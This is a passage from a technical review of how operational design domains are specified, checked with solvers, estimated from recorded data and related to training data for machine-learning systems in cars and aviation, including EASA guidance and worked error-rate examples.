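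This catches typing errors, but it does not show that 30 is a safe limit. The template also stores the number without a unit, so its meaning is unclear. Under the convention in ASAM's concept paper, a number without a unit is in SI units, so 30 would mean 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h.

The templates can also fill in default values. Skoglund and colleagues call their descriptions restrictive because authors must specify the parameters explicitly, but authors need to set only those without a default. A default can therefore add a condition to the domain that the author hasn't considered.

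The researchers assessed their approach against eight criteria of their own and judged that it met five fully and three partly. The three were human readability, managing safety requirements and linking descriptions to tests. Pkl has no built-in record of who changed a limit or why, so a safety team would need a separate version-control system.

### From YAML to a solver's answer

VeriODD, the tool that Rafie and colleagues built, checks a domain description with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. Their example is a domain for a parking-assistance system. With shorter names and a more compact layout, its YAML looks like this:

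```
supported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    lot_length: > 12 m
    curve: true
unsupported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    surface: [puddle, snow_covered]
    location: [on_shoulder, partly_in_lane]
domain:
  INCLUDE_AND: [supported]
  EXCLUDE_OR: [unsupported]
```

The first module requires a parking lot more than 12 metres long, with a curve. The second describes unsuitable conditions: a puddle or snow on the surface, together with a location on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The last module defines the domain as everything that meets the first description but not the second.

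The current situation is a lot 13 metres long with a curve, a snow-covered surface and a location on the shoulder. VeriODD translates the domain and the situation into SMT-LIB, a language that many solvers accept. SMT-LIB puts each operator before the things it applies to, so `(> lot_length 12)` means that the length is greater than 12. Leaving out the lines that declare the variables, the translation is:

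```
(define-fun supported () Bool
  (and (> lot_length 12) curve))

(define-fun unsupported () Bool
  (and (or (= surface "puddle")
           (= surface "snow_covered"))
       (or (= location "on_shoulder")
           (= location "partly_in_lane"))))

(define-fun domain () Bool
  (and supported (not unsupported)))

(assert (= lot_length 13))
(assert curve)
(assert (= surface "snow_covered"))
(assert (= location "on_shoulder"))
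(assert domain)
(check-sat)
```

Each `assert` line states a condition that must hold. The solver, Z3, searches for values of the variables that make all the assertions true together. It returns "satisfiable" if such values exist and "unsatisfiable" if they do not.

In this example, `supported` is true because 13 is greater than 12 and the lot has a curve. But `unsupported` is also true, because the surface is snowy and the location is the shoulder. That makes `domain` false, which contradicts the assertion that it is true. Z3 therefore returns "unsatisfiable", meaning the situation is outside the domain. If the user asserts only the `supported` module, Z3 returns "satisfiable", which shows that the exclusion caused the rejection.

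VeriODD can also check a domain description without a current situation. If it then returns "unsatisfiable", the description contradicts itself, for example by requiring the length of a lot to be both more than 12 metres and less than 10.

Rafie and colleagues tested VeriODD's translation with 145 unit tests, which compare its output with the output they expected. To measure speed, they checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against a domain with six variables and another with 1,000. The total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. They also report that the tool worked as intended on a carmaker's own material, which they cannot share because of confidentiality agreements. These results support the claim that VeriODD translates a domain description faithfully, but they were not meant to show that the description itself is correct.

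### Snow in an ordinary location

The parking example shows how easily someone could misread a domain description. The module of unsuitable conditions mentions snow, so a reader might assume that the system never operates on snow. But the word AND in that module means that it excludes a situation only if the surface and the location are both bad. Assuming that the lot is long enough and has a curve, the possible results are:

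| Surface | Location | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Marked bay | Inside |
| Dry | Shoulder | Inside |
| Snow-covered | Marked bay | Inside |
| Snow-covered | Shoulder | Outside |

This may be what the designers wanted, since snow could make the edge of a shoulder hard to see. If they wanted to exclude snow everywhere, they needed OR in that module. Z3 would accept either version, because both are free of contradictions.

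The same rules produce other results that a reviewer should question. They require a curve, so they exclude every straight parking lot. The only surface conditions they exclude are puddles and snow, so an icy shoulder is inside the domain. In the SMT-LIB version, the surface is a plain string, so "snow-covered" with a hyphen would not match the exclusion either, unless the tool caught the error earlier. A template like those of Skoglund and colleagues can prevent such mismatches by accepting only values from a fixed list.

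A reviewer can find such problems by asking for examples as well as checking for contradictions. If the reviewer asserts `domain` together with a snow-covered surface, Z3 searches for a snowy situation that the description allows. If it finds one, it can return the values, and an engineer can decide whether the system should park there.

### Possible membership and proven membership

In the parking example, the solver has a value for every attribute. A real vehicle may not supply them all, since a sensor can fail or give an uncertain reading. Suppose the vehicle has values for the length, the curve and the snow, but not for its location. The solver can then assign any location that satisfies the formulas, such as a marked bay, so it returns "satisfiable" even though the vehicle may be on the shoulder.

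"Satisfiable" therefore means only that the situation could be inside the domain. A monitor that treated this result as permission to operate would reject a snowy shoulder when the location sensor was working but accept it when the sensor failed.

To prove that a situation is inside the domain, the monitor has to ask the opposite question: could these known facts be true of a situation *outside* the domain? It does this by asserting the known facts together with the negation of the domain, `(not domain)`. If the result is "unsatisfiable", no possible value of the missing attributes would put the vehicle outside, so it must be inside. The two queries can give these results:

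| Known facts with the domain | Known facts with its negation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Certainly inside |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Certainly outside |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Undecided |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The known facts contradict each other |

With snow and an unknown location, both queries return "satisfiable", so the situation is undecided. A cautious monitor would treat it as outside. If the surface is dry, the second query returns "unsatisfiable" and the vehicle is certainly inside wherever it is, so its location matters only when the surface is bad. A lot 11 metres long is certainly outside, whatever the other attributes are.

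The same method works for uncertain measurements. If a sensor can only narrow the lot's length to between 11.5 and 13.5 metres, the monitor can assert that range instead of a single value. On a dry surface with a curve, the result is undecided, because the range includes lengths above and below the 12-metre limit. Shakeri lists measurement error among the problems his formal model does not yet address.

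When the vehicle has exact values for all the attributes, the two queries always give opposite answers, so one is enough. Rafie and colleagues describe only the first query, which is correct for their example, but a monitor needs both when data is missing.

### Beyond consistency

A check for contradictions can also miss errors, because a description passes if even one possible situation satisfies it. ASAM's concept paper contains such an error. The paper describes a vehicle that may drive at up to 80 km/h, or up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. One of its draft notations correctly bans speeds above 40 km/h in heavy fog, but then declares lower speeds suitable "EXCEPT WHEN heavy_fog". Taken literally, this means the vehicle may not drive in heavy fog at any speed. The description is still consistent, because clear weather satisfies it. To find the error, an engineer would have to query the solver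 specifically for an allowed situation with heavy fog.

Some attributes are too vague to check reliably, even though software can process them. For example, the templates of Skoglund and colleagues include separate true-or-false entries for "clear" and "blurred" lane markings, but two people looking at the same worn line might choose different values. ASAM wants every boundary to give a yes-or-no answer, but even a badly defined attribute can meet that requirement.

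Engineers can replace a vague word with numbers, but they also need to justify the numbers. In an example from ASAM's concept paper, rain is heavy when it falls at more than 5 mm/h *and* its drops are more than 1 mm across, so rain at 20 mm/h with drops of 0.9 mm is not heavy. The example only demonstrates the notation, but a solver would apply a similar rule in a real description even without evidence that cameras fail at those values. To choose such limits, engineers need to test the system or learn a boundary from recorded data.

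It is also hard to know whether the list contains the right attributes. ASAM's concept paper calls for descriptions that are complete relative to a taxonomy, meaning they place every listed attribute inside or outside the domain. But it says the taxonomy can never be complete. ISO likewise acknowledges that no practical ODD covers everything a vehicle may meet.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) selects attributes by working backwards from hazards. It uses fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of events that can lead to a failure, to find the conditions that contribute to each hazard. It then refines the limits on those conditions and expresses the result in a formal logic that links each attribute to the events it affects. An engineer can therefore see why rainfall is on the list, which the ISO taxonomy alone does not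 explain. But the analysis can find only the causes of hazards that someone has thought of, so vehicles in service may still encounter conditions that nobody listed.

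## Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Engineers who write a domain description by hand have to think of every condition and justify every limit. They can instead start from records of the conditions a system has already encountered. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, such as rainfall or speed, and the domain is a region around the points. The hard part is deciding how much of the empty space between and around the points to include.

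### Boxes and convex shapes

The simplest region is a box, which runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each attribute. Toxicologists use boxes with models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, for example, counts a compound as inside the box only if each of its features lies between the minimum and maximum in the training data. It combines this check with a test of the compound's distance from the centre of the data.

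A box cannot represent how attributes vary together. Suppose the robotaxi's records contain speeds of up to 40 km/h on dry streets and up to 15 km/h in rain, with rainfall reaching 2.5 mm/h. On a chart with rainfall on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, the points form an L, with a tall column at zero rainfall and a low strip to its right. The smallest box around the L includes the empty corner at the top right, so it allows 40 km/h in the heaviest recorded rain.

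A convex hull is the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around the points. Here its edge runs straight from 40 km/h in the dry to 15 km/h at 2.5 mm/h of rain, so at 1.25 mm/h the hull includes speeds up to 27.5 km/h, almost twice as fast as the car has ever driven in rain. Any convex region that covers the data has to fill in the inside of the L, because it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Two boxes, one for dry streets and one for rain, would fit exactly, but someone has to find where to divide the data, which is hard in ten dimensions.

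Convex shapes work better when engineers already know the rule that connects the attributes. *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025) describes the domain of an adaptive cruise control as a convex polytope, a convex region with flat sides. The gap to the vehicle ahead must be at least 5 metres and at least the distance the car travels in 0.9 seconds. The minimum gap is therefore 9 metres at 10 metres per second and 27 metres at 30. On a chart of gap against speed, the 0.9-second limit is a sloping line, which no single box can reproduce.

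Even this domain includes states from which the car cannot stay safe. A car travelling at 36 metres per second, 40 metres behind a vehicle moving at a constant 10, has a gap of 1.1 seconds and is therefore inside the domain. But at 4 metres per second squared, the hardest braking in Nenchev's models, it would need a gap of about 85 metres to slow to the other vehicle's speed without hitting it. Nenchev therefore computes a smaller safe set for each vehicle, which is the same idea as the recoverable region in runtime assurance. One of his three cars had a larger safe set than the others, mainly because its controller updated every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.2.

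With many attributes, a convex hull can also be too small. If there are more attributes than records, a new point almost never falls inside the hull, according to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020). More data does not always help. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that the hull of any finite sample can miss nearly all of the conditions that occur, even if the true region is convex. For example, if almost all of these conditions lie on the rim of a disc, a polygon drawn through some of them leaves out almost all of the others.

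Chemists have faced both problems in defining what they call a model's applicability domain. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, convex hulls and a probability density method rejected the most test compounds, which limited the models' use. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* finds that no single method is generally accepted.

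### Fuzzy regions learned from mistakes

Boxes and hulls have sharp edges, but a camera's performance often worsens gradually. A fuzzy region instead gives each set of conditions a degree of membership between 0 and 1. *Fuzzy Interpretation of Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses this approach to divide a domain into small fragments, so that a simulated car can adapt its driving smoothly as the weather changes.

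Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn fuzzy regions from an object detector's mistakes. They ran the detector on thousands of street images with labels for weather, scene and time of day, and measured properties such as brightness and contrast. An algorithm grouped the images into clouds, each with a typical example, the prototype, at its centre. An image's membership in a cloud depends on its distance *d* from the prototype and the cloud's spread *σ*:

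membership = 1 / (1 + *d*²/*σ*²)

Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of *σ* and 0.1 at 3*σ*. A rule for each cloud then predicts whether the detector will be reliable there. The detector was unreliable in two of the ten clouds, one from clear nights and the other from overcast days, both on city streets. The researchers wrote a description in the style of ISO 34503 that excludes these two clouds and includes the rest.

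This description is readable but rough, because it gives each excluded cloud as a single set of values, such as a brightness of 18.167, although the cloud covers a range. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one prototype may represent its cloud poorly. In their safety case, the detector still misses a relevant car in about 23 per cent of images from the conditions they kept. When they used the learned regions to monitor new images from inside the domain, the monitor caught none of the hazardous misses.

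### The kernel method

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) sets out, for aviation, how to capture a domain's parameters and the kinds of data a system may meet. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, build a region from the recorded conditions alone, without using data on how well the system performed in them. They wanted a procedure that always produces the same region from the same records, regardless of their order.

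The procedure begins with records labelled as inside the domain and any labelled as outside it. The program randomly sets aside some of the inside records for later use. It then removes duplicates from the rest, including records too close together for the instruments to distinguish. Each remaining record becomes an anchor point.

Every anchor has a kernel, a function that gives nearby conditions a score called the local affinity. For one attribute, the local affinity at a distance *d* from the anchor is

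local affinity = exp(−*d*² / 2*w*²)

where *w* is the kernel's width. The score is 1 at the anchor, 0.61 one width away, 0.14 at two widths and 0.01 at three. With several attributes, each has its own width, and the formula adds up their *d*²/*w*² terms.

To set the kernel widths, the program first calculates the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour. The widest kernels are √(ln *N*) times this median, where *N* is the number of anchors, or about 2.6 times the median for 1,000 anchors. That is wide enough to bridge the gaps between neighbours. Isolated anchors get much narrower kernels, since one stray record is weak evidence about the conditions around it.

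The local affinities *a*₁ to *a*ₙ at a point then combine into one overall score:

affinity = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ)

If two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The score never exceeds 1, and two anchors give more support than either alone. But faint affinities can also add up to a high score, as a hundred anchors that contribute only 0.05 each produce 0.994. Duplicates would also inflate the score, since two copies of an anchor that contributes 0.5 would count as 0.75.

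If there are outside records, engineers choose the highest affinity that any of them may have, such as 0.01. While any outside record exceeds this limit, the program finds the one with the highest affinity and shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends. However, it guarantees only that the supplied outside records are excluded, so a dangerous region with no records may remain inside the boundary.

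Finally, the program sets an affinity threshold, at or above which a point counts as inside the domain. Engineers first choose a false-exclusion rate, the share of genuine inside conditions they are willing to reject. With 99 held-out records and a rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among those records, because 0.1 × (99 + 1) = 10. A new record from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below the threshold. This holds for a domain of any shape, but only if the source stays the same, so a threshold set from summer records may reject more than 10 per cent of genuine inside conditions in winter. Choosing the threshold this way also does not limit how many outside points the program accepts.

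Christensen and colleagues tested the method on simulated domains whose true shape they knew. They scored each estimate by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered. On a banana-shaped domain with 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5, the kernels scored 0.775 and the convex hull 0.338. On a ring, the two methods scored almost the same, because the hole that the hull wrongly fills is only a sixteenth of the disc's area.

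In five dimensions, the same threshold was far too low. Many small affinities added up, so the region included 86 per cent of the outside points. Thresholds set from held-out records excluded at least 93 per cent of outside points in three simulated domains, one of them five-dimensional. Some standard density estimators ranked points slightly more accurately than the kernels did, so the method's reproducibility and its treatment of outside records are stronger reasons to use it than its accuracy.

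### Tests on collision-avoidance systems

The researchers also applied the method to simplified versions of ACAS X, a system under development to prevent collisions between aircraft. The vertical version advises pilots to climb or descend, and the horizontal version advises them to turn. Both already have a known, box-shaped domain. In the vertical version, the other aircraft can be up to 3,000 feet above or below, the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,000 feet per minute, and the closest approach can be up to 40 seconds away. The remaining attribute is the system's previous advice.

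For each version, the researchers built a region from recorded states and compared it with the box at a million test points. They drew half the points evenly from a slightly enlarged box and half from near the anchors. Precision is the share of accepted points that are in the box, and recall is the share of points in the box that the method accepts. The calibrated threshold below is for a false-exclusion rate of 10 per cent.

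| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 4 | 7 |
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test points in the box | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Precision | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall at the calibrated threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |
| Recall at a threshold near zero | 0.633 | 0.655 |

Recall is low because the recorded states leave large parts of each box empty. Many test points in the box are so far from every anchor that even a threshold near zero excludes them. The false-exclusion rate can still be 10 per cent because it applies to new records from the same source, whereas half of the test points are spread evenly over the enlarged box.

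High precision is easy to achieve in this test. The anchors are all inside the box, so nearly any point close to an anchor is inside it too. Even a region made of tiny balls around the anchors would score close to 1. The box also has no holes or curved edges to get wrong.

A further experiment on the vertical version did include a hole. The researchers marked a state as outside the domain if the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in height and no more than eight seconds from their closest approach. They chose 20,000 anchors from the other records and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from the hole.

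| Method | False-positive rate in the hole |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.547 |
| Kernels without outside records | 0.042 |
| Kernels with outside records | 0.0055 |

The hull did badly because it fills the space between records, and there are records on both sides of the hole, where the other aircraft is well above or well below. The kernels mostly stopped near the hole's edge. But to get the lowest rate, the researchers supplied 62,192 outside records, three times the number of anchors. Few projects will have so many examples of conditions to avoid. Where engineers can define a hole as simply as this one, they can also just write it as a rule.

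The horizontal version has a different difficulty in measuring distance. Bearings of 179 and −179 degrees are almost the same direction, but the kernels treat them as far apart. A car's domain would have more attributes like this, since there is no obvious distance between a motorway and a roundabout.

### Dense data and safe operation

The method treated the hole's 62,192 records as ordinary anchors until the researchers marked the hole as outside the domain. The central objection to the method, which Christensen and colleagues concede, is that the region shows where data are dense and not necessarily where operation is safe. The domain keeps unsafe conditions that were recorded and leaves out safe ones that were not. It is also impossible to tell from the records what the system is for. A collision-avoidance system arguably has to work when two aircraft are about to pass close together,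 so there is a good case for keeping those states in its domain.

Suppose the robotaxi drives past a school every afternoon and often brakes late for children. It has many records from that street, so the affinity there is high, and the late braking does not lower it. The car might handle thin fog well, but if it has never driven in any, the region excludes fog. A region drawn from records describes the conditions the system has encountered, not those its designers built it to handle, so it is closer to a sample of the target operational domain than to an ODD.

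Salvi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by basing their regions on whether the detector was right, and Nenchev does so by calculating whether the car can brake in time. But the first method needs the correct answer for every image, and the second needs a trustworthy model of the vehicle. Ordinary operating records may not include either. Christensen and colleagues also have not tested what happens when some records are mislabeled, or when conditions change between development and operation.

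The kernel method is still useful if the judgement about safety comes from somewhere else. A legacy system may have years of records but no written domain, and a region drawn from those records gives engineers a first draft to examine. Operators could also use the affinity for graded warnings, since it falls gradually as conditions move away from the anchors. They would need to choose the warning levels carefully, because the vertical system's calibrated threshold was 0.9923 and a warning set at 0.9 would come only after the aircraft had left the region.

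Recorded data may be most promising as a check on a list that experts have written. If the experts allow a combination of conditions with no similar records, it may be impossible, rare or untested, and someone should find out which. If the records contain a combination that the experts left out, the list may have a gap. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes that a model of which conditions occur together can also help with testing. The written list is still necessary because a reviewer can go through a description in ASAM's OpenODD format line by line, but not 622,110 anchor points.

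## The operating domain and the training data

Engineers who build a system with machine learning use recorded data both to train it and to describe its domain. The ODD is a commitment by the system's makers, and it can include conditions outside the training distribution, which depends on the examples they collected. For example, a manufacturer can add night driving to an ODD by editing one line, but this does not change what the model has learned.

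### Inside the domain but unlike the data

Suppose the robotaxi's ODD covers its mapped streets by day and by night, in dry weather and light rain. Its pedestrian detector learned from recordings that test drivers made on city streets and motorways. They drove at all hours in dry weather, but in rain only around midday. The car could then meet four kinds of situation:

| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
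|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A dry city street at midday | A city street in light rain at night |
| Outside the ODD | A dry motorway at midday | A snow-covered city street |

The car should refuse to drive in both situations outside the ODD. On the motorway, refusing only loses the company some business, since the detector would probably have worked. In snow, refusing prevents accidents, and the car can check for snow to decide when to refuse.

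Rain at night is the dangerous case for a safety claim. Every listed condition is within its limits, so the car drives and the safety claim applies, but the company's recordings contain no rainy nights. Nobody has evidence about how the detector performs when headlights reflect off wet asphalt in the dark. It may perform well, since models often cope with inputs somewhat unlike their training examples, but the company cannot find out by holding back some of its recordings as a test set. A separate detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs might raise an alarm on a rainy night. Otherwise, the company has to record some rainy nights or remove them from the ODD.

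### From the aircraft to the pixels

Aviation engineers derive a model's domain in stages. According to Kaakai and Adibhatla, they start with the operational domain of the whole aircraft and allocate all or part of it to a subsystem, then to the ML constituent, and finally to the model. At each stage the domain can stay the same, shrink to what is feasible, or grow to make the design more robust. The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper*, its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, has a similar scheme but uses the term ODD only for the constituent's domain.

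Kaakai and Adibhatla give the example of a subsystem that works during take-off. Its ML constituent has to handle speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. A take-off from an airport 500 feet below sea level is then inside the constituent's domain but outside the model's. The constituent must keep this input away from the model and could, for example, switch to another function. The developers could set this restriction only because they knew about the gap in their data.

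The Mach limit in the example may also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the design excludes them or the developers have missed a requirement. In the second case, the actual operating domain extends to Mach 0.5, and data collected to match the written limit would not cover speeds above that limit.

Engineers also have to translate the conditions in a domain into properties of the model's input. An aircraft's domain might include landing at dusk, but a vision model receives only pixels, so engineers add parameters that describe the image, such as brightness, contrast and blur. At dusk the image is darker and the runway stands out less from the grass. The camera also needs a longer exposure, so vibration blurs the image more. EASA wants developers to trace each of the constituent's parameters to the matching parameter of the operational domain,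 where there is one.

This translation loses some information. A picture taken under a thundercloud at noon can have the same mean brightness as one taken at dusk, but without the low sun or the glare of the runway lights. A data set could therefore cover the whole brightness range without including any images taken at dusk. EASA acknowledges that some computer vision parameters, including weather and time of year, need to be defined by meaning, and it asks experts to review them.

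### Edge cases, outliers and novelties

Kaakai and Adibhatla also categorize the data that a model may receive. The examples below are for the take-off model, whose domain covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 0 to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at the end of its range | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
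| Corner case | Two or more parameters at the ends of their ranges | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Data that a processing error has moved into the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Data inside the domain that a missing parameter would have excluded | A take-off in unusually warm air |

The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter at an extreme, which would make every edge case a corner case too, so the table follows the paper's examples instead. The paper also treats some corners as infeasible. For example, a stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet is at the limits for both speed and altitude, but no runway is that high, so the point counts as an outlier.

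A point's category depends on which domain is used to classify it. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, because the constituent's domain extends below sea level.

Novelties are the hardest category to handle. In the example, the domain lists only altitude and Mach number. The same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air than in cold air, so a model trained on flights in cold air can respond in warm air as if the aircraft were flying at a different speed, even though both listed parameters look normal. Kaakai and Adibhatla point out that a monitor may be unable to detect a novelty, because engineers would have made it a parameter if they had known to look for it. A check on the model's output can catch some of the consequences, but the main defence is to find the missing parameter during development.

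The robotaxi's rainy night differs in that the ODD deliberately includes it and no parameter is missing, but the training data does not cover it. In Kaakai and Adibhatla's scheme, a rainy night is nominal data that the developers did not use in training. A midday street almost identical to one in the recordings falls into the same category, so a team could categorize every point correctly and still overlook the gap.

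### Requirements for the data

EASA's guidance asks developers to show several things about their data, including its completeness, representativeness and traceability:

- **Completeness** means that the data covers the whole ODD and all the requirements. Developers can check this by dividing the domain into small boxes and counting the examples in each, among other methods. EASA expects most assessments to need extensive expert judgement, because developers rarely have reliable information about how often things occur in the domain.
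- **Representativeness** means that the examples are an independent sample from "the right distribution". Standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of a simple parameter, such as altitude or brightness, with the expected one. They are less useful for whole images, since nobody can list every possible background.
- **Traceability** means that developers can follow each data set back to its source, through every intermediate version, and repeat each operation.

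For safety-related uses, the test set must also share no data points with the training data, and it should ideally come from real recordings.

*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) notes that EASA specifies properties of the ODD but not what format or method developers should use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes processes for deriving a constituent's ODD, with collision avoidance as its test case.

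The guidance is also not yet law. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper*, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, among other techniques. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, often in a simulator, so there may be no fixed data set to check for completeness.

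An industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324, and Kaakai and Adibhatla wrote their paper as part of the groundwork. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development.

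The corresponding document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles and was a draft when Kaakai and Adibhatla wrote. They argue that aviation cannot simply adopt automotive guidance, because aviation is regulated differently, has stricter assurance requirements and has its own established engineering practices.

### A data set for detecting drones

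In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues followed EASA's guidance and an interim version of ED-324 to build a system that detects drones entering a protected area. A radar finds objects up to 5 kilometres away but classifies small ones poorly, so a camera with a machine-learning model confirms what they are.

Experts first wrote scenarios. In one, a drone half a metre wide approaches at 1 metre per second from 450 metres away, over an urban area, at two o'clock on a clear winter afternoon. The team turned the scenarios into limits for the whole system, and then into limits on the images that the model receives. Some of them correspond roughly as follows:

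| System | Images |
|---|---|
| Drones between 0.5 and 1 m in size | Objects of 20 to 400 px², 95 per cent of them no more than 100 px² |
| Drones may enter from any side | Objects spread uniformly across the image |
| Urban, suburban or rural surroundings | Backgrounds from clear sky to complex grass |
| From 6 am to 10 pm, sunny to slightly cloudy | Mean brightness within a set range |

In the last row, the hours include dusk and, in winter, several hours of darkness, but the lighting condition has no value for either. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the system should work at dusk. The software can check this against the brightness range, but only by using the mean brightness.

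The team then compared its existing images with these limits and judged that object size complied, because almost 95 per cent of the boxes around objects were smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. If the limit of "100 px²" is an area, a box of 100 by 100 pixels is a hundred times too large. The team probably meant the length of a side, but a reviewer would have to confirm this with them.

Object positions did not meet the requirement, since 70 per cent of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre of the image. A model trained on these images could learn to detect drones only in the centre and miss one entering from the side. To correct this, a program surrounded each image with background images and cropped a randomly placed window of 640 by 640 pixels that still contained the drone. This spread the drones evenly without changing their size. The team also combined images into mosaics and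 varied the brightness. The final data set was more than three times as large as the original.

The new images show the same drones as before in new positions. Belcaid and colleagues point out that several pictures of one real intrusion are not independent, and the same is true of several crops of one picture. They divided the data into training, validation and test sets only after making the new images. Unless all the crops of a picture stay in the same set, the model is tested partly on drones it has already seen, and its results will look too good.

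The uniform spread is also the team's choice rather than an observed pattern. The radar would normally point the camera at the drone, so most drones would appear near the centre, as in the original data. The team deliberately ignored this because the radar's positions are uncertain. That is sensible for a system that must not miss an intruder, but the resulting data represents the written ODD and may not represent what the camera will usually see. The average error on the test set could therefore differ from the average error in service, even if every image is realistic.

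### Fog at night

A data set that does match the usual mix of conditions has the opposite weakness, because it contains few examples of rare ones. Suppose the robotaxi's makers extend its ODD to fog. Fog at night accounts for 0.1 per cent of its driving, and the pedestrian detector makes errors on 10 per cent of images there and 0.5 per cent of images elsewhere. Fog at night then adds very little to the average error:

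0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points

A pedestrian in fog at night faces an error rate twenty times the usual one, but this raises the detector's overall error rate only from 0.50 to 0.51 per cent. In a random test set of 10,000 images, that means about 51 errors instead of 50, while chance alone typically moves the total by about seven. The set would contain about ten images of fog at night, and there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that the detector would get all ten right.

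Engineers can respond by oversampling, which means including more examples of a rare condition than would occur naturally. If they raise fog at night to 10 per cent of the training data, the model has more examples to learn from, and errors in those conditions count for much more during training. This may make the model slightly worse in ordinary conditions, so engineers need to check those too.

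Oversampling helps even more in testing. A test set with 1,000 images of fog at night can measure the error rate there to within about 2 percentage points, whereas ten images say almost nothing. But the simple average over this test set is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

which is nearly three times the error rate in service. To recover the true figure, engineers weight each condition's error rate by its real share of driving, 99.9 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which gives 0.51 per cent again.

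An oversampled data set does not represent ordinary driving, and its makers should not claim that it does. They can claim that the images within each condition are representative of that condition, and that they know how common each condition is. The first claim needs evidence that the images are varied, because a thousand images from one foggy night on one street are closer to a single example than to a thousand. The second needs evidence such as weather records and driving logs. EASA's phrase "the right distribution" is compatible with this approach if developers state which distribution they mean and why.

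### What learning theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of how well a model's performance on known examples predicts its performance on new ones. EASA asks developers for a generalisation bound, a statement that with high probability the model's average error in operation will be close to its average error during development. A classic bound is

gap < √((*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*)

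where *N* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. With a million examples, a *d* of 1,000 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the gap is below 8.7 percentage points. With a *d* of one million, the bound is 83 points, which is useless. EASA concedes that for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

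Developers can get a tighter bound from a separate test set, because this bound does not depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the true average error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error.

This guarantee holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images the system receives in service. An ODD usually specifies which conditions are allowed but not how often they occur, so two cities can fit the same ODD and have different distributions. If the robotaxi moves to a city where 5 per cent of driving is in fog at night, its average error rises from 0.51 to about 0.98 per cent. The guarantee from the first city then no longer applies, even though the car, the model and the ODD are unchanged.

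Even in the first city, the guarantee is about an average. The most that an average can reveal about one condition is

error rate in the condition ≤ average error rate / the condition's share

For fog at night, this is 0.51 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent, or 510 per cent. The detector could therefore miss every pedestrian on every foggy night and still have an average error rate of 0.51 per cent. To prove from the average alone that the error rate there is below 1 per cent, the developers would have to get the average below 0.001 per cent.

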